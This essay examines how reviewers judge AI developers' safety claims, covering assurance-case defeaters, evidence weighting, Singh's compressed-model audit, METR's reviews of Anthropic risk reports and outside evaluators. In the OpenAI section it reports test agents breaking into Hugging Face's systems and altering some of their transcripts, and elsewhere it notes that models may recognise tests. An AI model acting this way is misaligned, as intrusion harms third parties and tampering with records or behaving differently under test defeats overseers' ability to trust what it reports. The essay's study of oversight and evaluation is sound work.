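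To conclude from a clean sample that the error rate is within the clinic's limit, the reviewer has to establish that the notes were drawn at random, that the pharmacist would have noticed a wrong drug, and that the errors were independent. If all three hold, finding no errors in 1,000 notes puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate at 0.3%, well within the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect the smaller claims together to guarantee the larger one. Where they don't, the reviewer should note the gap in the argument.

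The reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are facts that would invalidate the argument if true. The vendor may have picked the notes, which the clinic could refute by showing that its own staff drew them. The vendor may also have updated the software in April, in which case the clinic could limit the claim to March. Finally, errors may cluster by doctor, which could raise the upper limit to 1.4%, as in the earlier example of 20 notes from each of 50 doctors. The evidence would then no longer support the claim.

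Clustering would not contradict the claim either, because it is not evidence that the scribe makes mistakes, so the finding would be undecidable. To contradict the claim, the reviewer would need evidence of a high error rate, such as 60 wrong drugs in another random sample of a thousand notes.

In a finished assurance case, someone has refuted every defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) or accepted it as a small remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby value the search for defeaters because the people who write and review these cases tend to be complacent and to notice evidence that confirms what they already believe. A reviewer can also start from the opposite claim, that the system is unsafe, and try to refute it.

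Reviewers can miss problems that they don't think to look for. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the Boeing 737 Max crashes to a failure to address the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. They would accept a conclusion only if nobody could conceive of new information that would change it. Few claims about current AI systems would meet that standard. Bloomfield and Rushby say that black-box methods such as random testing give very low confidence, and that the field lacks theories for predicting how a system will behave in use from what testers measure.

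### Evidence copied from one source

An argument can also look stronger than it is because several pieces of evidence come from the same place. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measuring how much a piece of evidence adds, and one of the measures they give, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of this ratio:

probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if the claim is false

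Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that a vendor deletes its recordings after 30 days. The vendor then supplies a security summary that describes the deletion. If the hospital would expect such a summary from 80% of vendors that delete recordings and 40% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the hospital should raise its estimate to about 67%. A second, independently written document with the same ratio would raise it to 80%.

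But suppose the second document is a reseller's brochure copied from the vendor's summary. The brochure would describe the deletion whether or not it happens, so its ratio is 1 and belief stays at 67%. Even a 10% chance that the reseller had checked independently would raise belief only to about 68%. A reviewer therefore needs to know where each document's author got the information.

The same problem can affect a developer's safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents the company's case as numbered claims and subclaims. One claim is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Anthropic gives four reasons, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these models received, and tests of their behaviour. Each reason alone is meant to show at most that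 such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are sufficiently independent, but two of the four reasons here may share a weakness. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the behavioural tests would be weaker evidence, and so would the company's experience with earlier models if it judged them by similar tests.

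### False claims and unsupported claims

A claim can be true even if the evidence offered for it is poor. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited claims that compressed language models perform as well as the originals, and assessed whether each claim was true separately from whether the evidence for it was good. Developers compress models to save money, for example by quantization, and often describe the loss in performance as "negligible".

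The usual evidence that a compressed model matches its original is that the two have almost the same score on a benchmark. As with product updates, similar scores can hide a lot of change, because gains and losses on individual questions cancel out. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models had answered different questions correctly.

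To show that two models are equivalent, a tester first has to say how large a difference would be too small to matter. This is the margin. The tester then needs enough questions to rule out a larger difference. Singh uses a standard formula, which can be written as:

questions needed = 6.18 × disagreement rate / margin²

The disagreement rate is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The constant corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring two models equivalent and an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when there is no difference. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 questions but disagreed on 17.7% of them. With a margin of two points, the test needed about 2,730 questions, so the experiment couldn't establish equivalence, but it also didn't show that the versions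 differed by more than the margin.

In 1,207 of the 1,707 published comparisons, or about 71%, the data showed neither equivalence within two points nor a detectable difference. A reviewer would have to call equivalence within that margin undecidable for these comparisons.

#### The audit of 17 claims

Singh took the claims from research papers, official model cards and vendors' documentation. Singh fixed the protocol and the list of claims before calculating any verdicts, to avoid choosing rules that would produce a particular result. Two separate sessions with a language model extracted the details of each claim, the second without access to the first's output, and Singh resolved every disagreement between them. Singh acknowledges that the sessions were not statistically independent because they used the same model. They could both misread a passage in the same way.

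One claim turned out to be ineligible because the sentence recorded for it did not appear in its source. The other 16 gave these results:

| What Singh checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the source set a numerical margin in advance? | None of 16 |
| Did it release the answers to each question for the tasks it relied on? | None of 16, though three released answers for other tasks |
| Did it report enough for Singh's calculation? | 11 of 16 |
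| Was the test large enough for a margin of two points? | Ten of those 11; the other depends on the assumed disagreement rate |

Singh calls none of the claims false and says that several are very probably correct. The last row is also more favorable to the developers than the first two. Most of the tests that Singh could assess were large enough, provided the disagreement rates resembled those in the published comparisons. But a claim can still fail a large enough test, and readers could not run the paired test because nobody had released the answers it requires.

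The protocol was fixed in advance but still left room for interpretation. Singh had written that the audit would use a margin of two points and also a claim's own margin where the source stated one. Singh first used two points throughout and found one claim below the required size. Singh then reread the rule and treated the largest drop in score that each source reported as that source's own margin, which put five claims below the required size. That was a mistake, because the reported drops were measured results, not limits set beforehand. Singh later went back to two points throughout, which left only the original claim below the required size, and published the earlier figures with the reason for the change.

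#### The Praxa ledger

*When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (Creadore and Woakz, 2026), an audit of the AI agent system Praxa, grades claims using a wider set of categories: verified, supported, preliminary, hypothesis, not established and rejected. Creadore has a Praxa email address, so this seems to be at least partly a company auditing its own system.

The "not established" grade serves the same purpose as Singh's refusal to call claims false. Creadore and Woakz explain that it describes the limits of their audit and does not mean that a capability is absent. "Preliminary", "hypothesis" and "not established" appear to subdivide what a reviewer using three possible findings would call undecidable. The extra detail can help a developer decide what to test next, but a buyer should not treat "preliminary" as a weak form of "supported".

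Singh's categories describe whether a test was fit to support a claim, so they have no equivalent of "rejected", whereas the Praxa ledger grades the claims themselves. Creadore and Woakz let a calculation count as verified even if nobody has repeated the experiment behind it. In one trial in Praxa's records, the system condensed a long conversation to save on processing. The next request used 94% less input, but the saving was 47% when the researchers included the request that did the condensing. They verified the arithmetic for both figures without rerunning the trial. Neither figure measures how much customers would save.

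In another record, a true statement can suggest a false one. Praxa's developers tested how its software chose tools in 139 cases and reported no failures that would block a release. The software had failed 27 of the cases, but the developers had exempted them all as known gaps. A reviewer should find that the record supports the statement about blocking failures but contradicts any claim that the software passed every case.

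### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic center on the difference between disagreeing with a claim and disagreeing with the argument for it. In May 2026, METR published its assessment of part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR reviewed the claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that an AI system that could do research by itself might greatly speed up the development of dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI.

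#### Anthropic's argument

As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reconstructs it, Anthropic's argument ran as follows:

1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and serves as an early indicator for other fields.
2. Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
3. It was therefore not close to fully automating AI research or research in other key fields.
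4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

The second step required evidence about what the model could do. Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer rule out the ability in question. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

METR saw material that the public did not. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research, the survey questions, and details of its follow-up with respondents. METR also had, from an earlier review, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a related report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also described examples of the model's mistakes in correspondence.

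#### The staff survey

METR's most serious criticism of the survey concerned its answer options. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 respondents could have chosen it whether they thought the chance was 40% or zero. Like the incomplete logs discussed earlier, the survey results could therefore fit either a reassuring account or an alarming one.

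METR was also sceptical that people answering surveys can accurately judge AI's effects on people's work, because of its experience running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It was especially sceptical of estimates of how much more someone could get out of a model that the respondents had not used for long.

The survey's wording could have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was one of its main inputs in deciding whether the model had reached a capability level that would call for stricter safeguards. It put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

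Five respondents gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that, after it clarified the question, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the process would not correct errors in the other direction.

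One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic's summary counted the missing answer as a no. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not given a direct answer. METR dropped the criticism from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

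METR rated the small number of respondents as a minor issue. Even 160 respondents would not have solved the problem with the answer options. They would also have been colleagues with access to much of the same internal information, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than 160 independent judgements.

#### Gaps in the argument

METR also found that Anthropic had not given an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, a gap that a better survey would not fix. METR thought AI research probably would be automated first, but wanted evidence such as comparisons between AI and human experts in several fields.

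The other gap is an example of a defeater. Anthropic argued that its model could not fully automate research, but the danger might not require full automation. Progress could still become much faster if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Step 3 of the argument could therefore be true even if step 4 is false. METR was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

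#### Agreeing with an unsupported conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It had its own measurements of what Opus 4.6 could do, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed without this outside evidence.

That result is easy to misreport. Saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic leaves out that the company's case was inadequate, but saying only that METR found the case inadequate suggests that METR thought the model was dangerous. METR avoided this by rating each important claim separately on the information provided, the quality of the reasoning, and whether METR agreed with it. In the updated review, METR agreed with the overall conclusion and rated the information sufficient, but found significant problems with the reasoning.

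METR had viewed an earlier report more favourably. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen and made three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

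METR again had non-public material, including an unredacted report and an internal review, and it interviewed key employees. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on. It still disagreed on some points. For example, the model might follow simple harmful motives without writing them in its reasoning, and Anthropic's tests would then miss them. But METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities, and judged the report's evidence strong enough overall to support the conclusion.

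Although METR agreed with both conclusions, Anthropic's own case was adequate in 2025 but not in 2026. The two reports dealt with different risks, so this doesn't show that Anthropic had become less careful. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests, so the 2026 case relied heavily on staff opinion.

How much a reviewer's agreement supports a claim also depends on what the reviewer could examine. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a lighter METR review that used only the internal version of the August report. With that access, reviewers can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence Anthropic described, but not whether the description matches the underlying records.

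### When silence counts against a claim

METR agreed in May partly because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. The lack of reports was reasonable evidence because many people were using the model, and some of them would probably have noticed and said so. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence when people would be unlikely to report a problem even if there were one.

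Suppose a vendor claims to test every update before release but has published nothing about these tests. The stakeholder starts out 80% confident that the claim is true. If the claim were true, the vendor would have published documentation 90% of the time. If it were false, the vendor would still have published something that looked like documentation 30% of the time. The probability that the claim is true, given silence, is:

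(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 36%

In the second case, publishing details would help attackers, so vendors seldom do it. A true claim would be documented 20% of the time and a false one 10%. The same calculation then gives an undocumented claim a 0.64 / 0.82, or about 78%, chance of being true. The table shows both cases for 100 vendors who make this claim, 80 of them truthfully.

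| | Silent vendors whose claim is true | Silent vendors whose claim is false | Share of silent vendors whose claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication is normal | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| Secrecy is normal | 64 | 18 | 78% |

In both cases the reviewer finds the claim undecidable. That finding does not by itself count against the claim, but the reason the evidence is missing can. The reviewer should therefore report whether a vendor with a true claim would normally have produced the missing document, so that the stakeholder can tell whether its absence is a cause for concern.

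The percentages in such a calculation are usually guesses, but a reviewer can look at what comparable firms do. None of the 16 sources in Singh's audit released the answers needed to check its claim. When such releases are that rare, a reviewer can infer almost nothing from a missing file about whether a particular claim is true. The inference also depends on whether the reviewer could have found the evidence if it existed. Creadore and Woakz had no direct access to the service that stored Praxa's run traces, so they rightly declined to infer from an unavailable trace that a study had never taken place.

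When a vendor has not published evidence for a claim, a reviewer can learn more by asking for it, even if the vendor refuses. A vendor may have good reasons not to publish its test records, but fewer reasons to stop a reviewer reading them on site under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor refuses that too, the stakeholder should usually lower its confidence in the claim further, unless the vendor can explain why even this access would be unsafe or unlawful.

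METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible innocent explanation. METR had read the evidence and was free to disclose whether its findings depended on it, so the redactions give readers little reason to doubt the findings. However, readers can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because METR considered much of the evidence open to more than one interpretation.

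Leaving out uncertainty is harder to excuse. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research significantly, but still by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

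In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public sentence in August would not have known that Anthropic itself was unsure whether it was above or below two.

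## Whether the reviewer can be relied on

Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic have to take much of it on METR's word, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. To a lesser degree, this is true of every review that uses confidential material. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators such as METR are not lying outright.

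Outright lying is probably rare. A likelier danger is that the company under review influences the result without anyone writing anything false. How far it can do so depends on the terms of the review:

- who chose the reviewer, since a company can pick a lenient one
- who pays, since a reviewer who needs the next fee has a reason to please
- who set the questions, since a company can leave out the awkward ones
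- how much time the reviewer had, since a short visit means relying on whatever the company has prepared
- who can edit or block the report

Refusing payment doesn't make a reviewer fully independent. METR's policy is to take no money from companies for assessing their systems, but it still needs their permission to see those systems. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve when the evaluator works on the company's premises and uses its computers.

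### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, and the third, under contract to METR, was from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

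The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark they were working on had contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the last one, and the investigators' answer was broadly yes, which shifts some of the blame to the benchmark. The question was still fair, because many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible.

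The agreement excluded several things that a customer or regulator would want to know. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI limited the period under review to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from the last week. OpenAI has said that related behaviour began in May and that its own systems remained compromised after 13 July.

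The investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so they could not test an explanation by running the model again under different conditions. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

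OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Comparing two records this way can reveal omissions, although OpenAI had supplied both. The agents had altered some of the transcripts, but the investigators found only small and obvious changes.

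Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the investigators to read in six days, so they had to hand most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no specific case of it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. An openly published model, run on OpenAI's machines, might have usefully checked its work without exposing the transcripts to a competitor.

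### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. This right was broad because almost everything the investigators learned on site was non-public. OpenAI used it to remove some context about how the main model was trained and used, and to limit direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators' private report to the company had contained over 100 quotations, and they paraphrased some of the ones they had to leave out.

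The investigators state at the top of the public report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing further "that was important to our conclusions". This is informative because they could not honestly have said it if OpenAI had removed a vital piece of evidence and refused to let them describe it. But the investigators decided what was important, and a reader with different concerns might have disagreed. For instance, details of the main model's training might matter little to an account of what happened in July but a great deal to someone who wants to know whether it will happen again.

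OpenAI also gave feedback on the draft, and the investigators corrected it and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

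OpenAI published its own report on the incident, which drew partly on the investigators' report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so their findings should not be read as endorsing it.

### Was it independent?

Some critics refused to call the report independent. They pointed out that OpenAI could redact it and, if it disliked the result, could deny the investigators access and free computing next time. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes. Others objected to the narrow range of dates and questions.

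The critics are right about OpenAI's leverage, and the investigators' own account of their judgement calls supports them. Nothing published shows that OpenAI changed a conclusion, but its leverage is a reason to read the findings differently depending on whom they favour. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a stakeholder thinks a system is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk, and could hear from either of two reviewers. A frank reviewer reports low risk for 90% of low-risk systems and, mistakenly, for 20% of high-risk ones. A reviewer who fears losing access reports low risk for 98% of low-risk systems and 50% of high-risk ones.

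| Reviewer | Chance that the risk is low after a reassuring report | Chance that the risk is high after a worrying report |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 82% | 89% |
| Afraid of losing access | 66% | 96% |

A reviewer who fears losing access has a reason to soften criticism, which makes their bad news more convincing than their reassurance. Much of what the investigators reported was embarrassing to OpenAI, and there is little reason to think the investigators exaggerated it. Passages that make the agents' behaviour look milder call for more caution, especially as the investigators themselves worried that GPT-5.6 Sol had described that behaviour too charitably.

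There is a good case for publishing findings like these if the terms appear with them. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the incident. They add that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, where SB 53 covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents". Without the investigation, the public would have had to rely on accounts from the two companies involved. Stating the limits also helped, because OpenAI supplied the fuller set of transcripts after the investigators complained about the earlier one.

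Cotra argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the reviewers too. A company gains little by choosing a friendly evaluator if other scientists can see that the evaluator's evidence is thin. The investigators published an appendix on their methods, though not their prompts or code, and Cotra says of the result, "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". That seems too generous, because a reader can assess the reasoning about the published excerpts but can't tell whether the excerpts are typical.

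Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. It is an excellent precedent for letting outsiders in early, but companies could also cite it to justify limiting the next investigators to six days and seven questions.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR had negotiated somewhat different terms for a broader study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it published in May 2026. The study assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

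The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response. This was an improvement on some of METR's other engagements. As late as October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report on terms that let the company veto publication, though it did not do so.

Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the study without METR announcing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, just as they can't tell which vendors withdrew from a published benchmark of legal research tools. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says this removed several interesting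 details from the report.

METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. A careful reviewer might reasonably leave out a weak claim for any client. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss to a buyer or regulator, who may want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

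### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. The case for this is that much of what matters happens before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model come too late to catch harm it does inside the company during development. Such tests also reveal little about the procedures and controls around the model.

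Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Each has a limited subject.

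| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
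| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, starting in early December |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may request more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, which will help readers tell whether Transluce looked for a problem and did not find it, or had no chance to find it.

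Transluce controls its report, though OpenAI has the right to request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and inside access is most valuable for those models. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an oversight body outside the company's management. The public will have to trust that committee to act on any serious findings.

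Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a different rule for what employees say, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or a misunderstood remark. But interviews can reveal unwritten shortcuts, which are among the hardest facts to establish by other means.

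Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This distinction is sensible but may be difficult to enforce when a finding is both unfavourable and confidential.

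These terms drew criticism for falling short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

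Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but thinks they do not meet Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. That refusal is some evidence of independence. But stakeholders should not count work done mainly to help a company's researchers improve their models as checking the company's claims on the public's behalf.

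### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows what reviewers can achieve with deep access and what readers may lose. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. These staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

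METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Brinsa complains that the public "got the verdict without the evidence".

That is only partly fair, because METR did publish some of the numbers. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. The difference might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

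A reader can conclude from these figures that progress on the benchmarks has probably sped up, but not whether it has sped up slightly or a lot. Even with the hidden evidence, METR does not seem to have settled the amount, since it would not have been surprised by an overall figure near 1.3 or 3. The two ranges measure somewhat different things, but they are about equally wide.

METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, depends more on its judgement. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and says that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence. A reader can reasonably treat the 80% as the opinion of well-informed people who had no obvious reason to inflate it, but not as a measurement.

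METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table can't restore what Anthropic removed, but it could help a regulator with the power to demand documents decide what to ask for, unlike a general notice that information was withheld. METR similarly described every redaction that mattered to its companion review of Anthropic's risk report.

### Depth of access against independence

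Evaluators with more access to a company tend to be more dependent on it. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum between a small group of embedded evaluators, who have a lot of access, and a large body of auditors, who have less access but more independence. The researchers who tested legal research tools for hallucinations were at the independent end. They chose their own questions and published their own scores, which the vendors could not redact, but the researchers could not examine how the tools worked inside.

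Whether an independent reviewer or one with more inside access is better depends on the claim. If a vendor claims that its scribe rarely names a wrong drug, a hospital can test this on its own recordings and has little reason to accept a reviewer whose report the vendor can edit. Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that more queries can sometimes make up for less access. But no number of queries can show whether a developer monitored every internal use of its models. For that claim, a reviewer without inside access can contribute little, and a partly dependent reviewer is better than none.

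Some of the reviewers' dependence on companies comes from terms that the companies could change without revealing more secrets. A company could fix the length of an engagement in advance and give up the right to end it over an unwelcome finding. It could also let an outside body choose the evaluators or hear disputes over redactions. Transluce can already take disagreements to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a step in this direction, though the committee belongs to the foundation's board.

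Having several evaluators who work separately would also help, since a company that wanted a favourable result would have to influence all of them. OpenAI's four assessors don't provide much of this protection yet, because they mostly cover different subjects and so will seldom check one another's findings.

Cotra has a more basic doubt about hiring auditors to verify companies' claims. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk, so evaluators should spend more of their time producing new evidence. This argument is persuasive for that risk, but many claims about deployed systems are much easier to specify, such as whether a person approved an email or whether a filter screened every conversation. An auditor who has the records can check those claims now.

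### The White House commitments

Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged, in Anthropic's words, to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic's wording of the pledge does not specify who sets the auditors' questions, how long the auditors may stay or who may edit their reports. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and considers that plausible. If they do, a company can meet the commitment with assessors whose staff it has approved, whose access it controls and whose reports it can ask to have redacted.

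## When a limited answer is justified

A review often ends with mixed findings. The evidence supports one claim, contradicts another and can't settle a third, but the stakeholder still has to decide whether to use the system. A plain yes or no would leave out some of these findings. The reviewer can instead give a limited answer to the trust question, one that states its scope, assumptions, strength and expiry date.

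Accountants have long experience of writing limited answers. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, contains their rules for checking subjects other than past financial statements, such as a company's claim that it complied with a law.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

The standard has two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk the auditor accepts of approving information that is materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to the people using it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce this risk to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a greater risk, but the result must still be "meaningful", which the IAASB defines as likely to raise users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount.

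In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor may rely more on questioning staff, examine fewer items and do little or no testing of controls. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor has to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and establish that the firm has put them in place, and can't do this only by asking staff. For the email agent, limited assurance might rest on interviews and a few dozen emails, while reasonable assurance would probably require matching deliveries to approvals. Even reasonable assurance isn't certainty, because auditors test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

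Auditors also word their conclusions differently at the two strengths of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the firm complied, while with limited assurance, the auditor reports only that they found nothing to suggest that it didn't.

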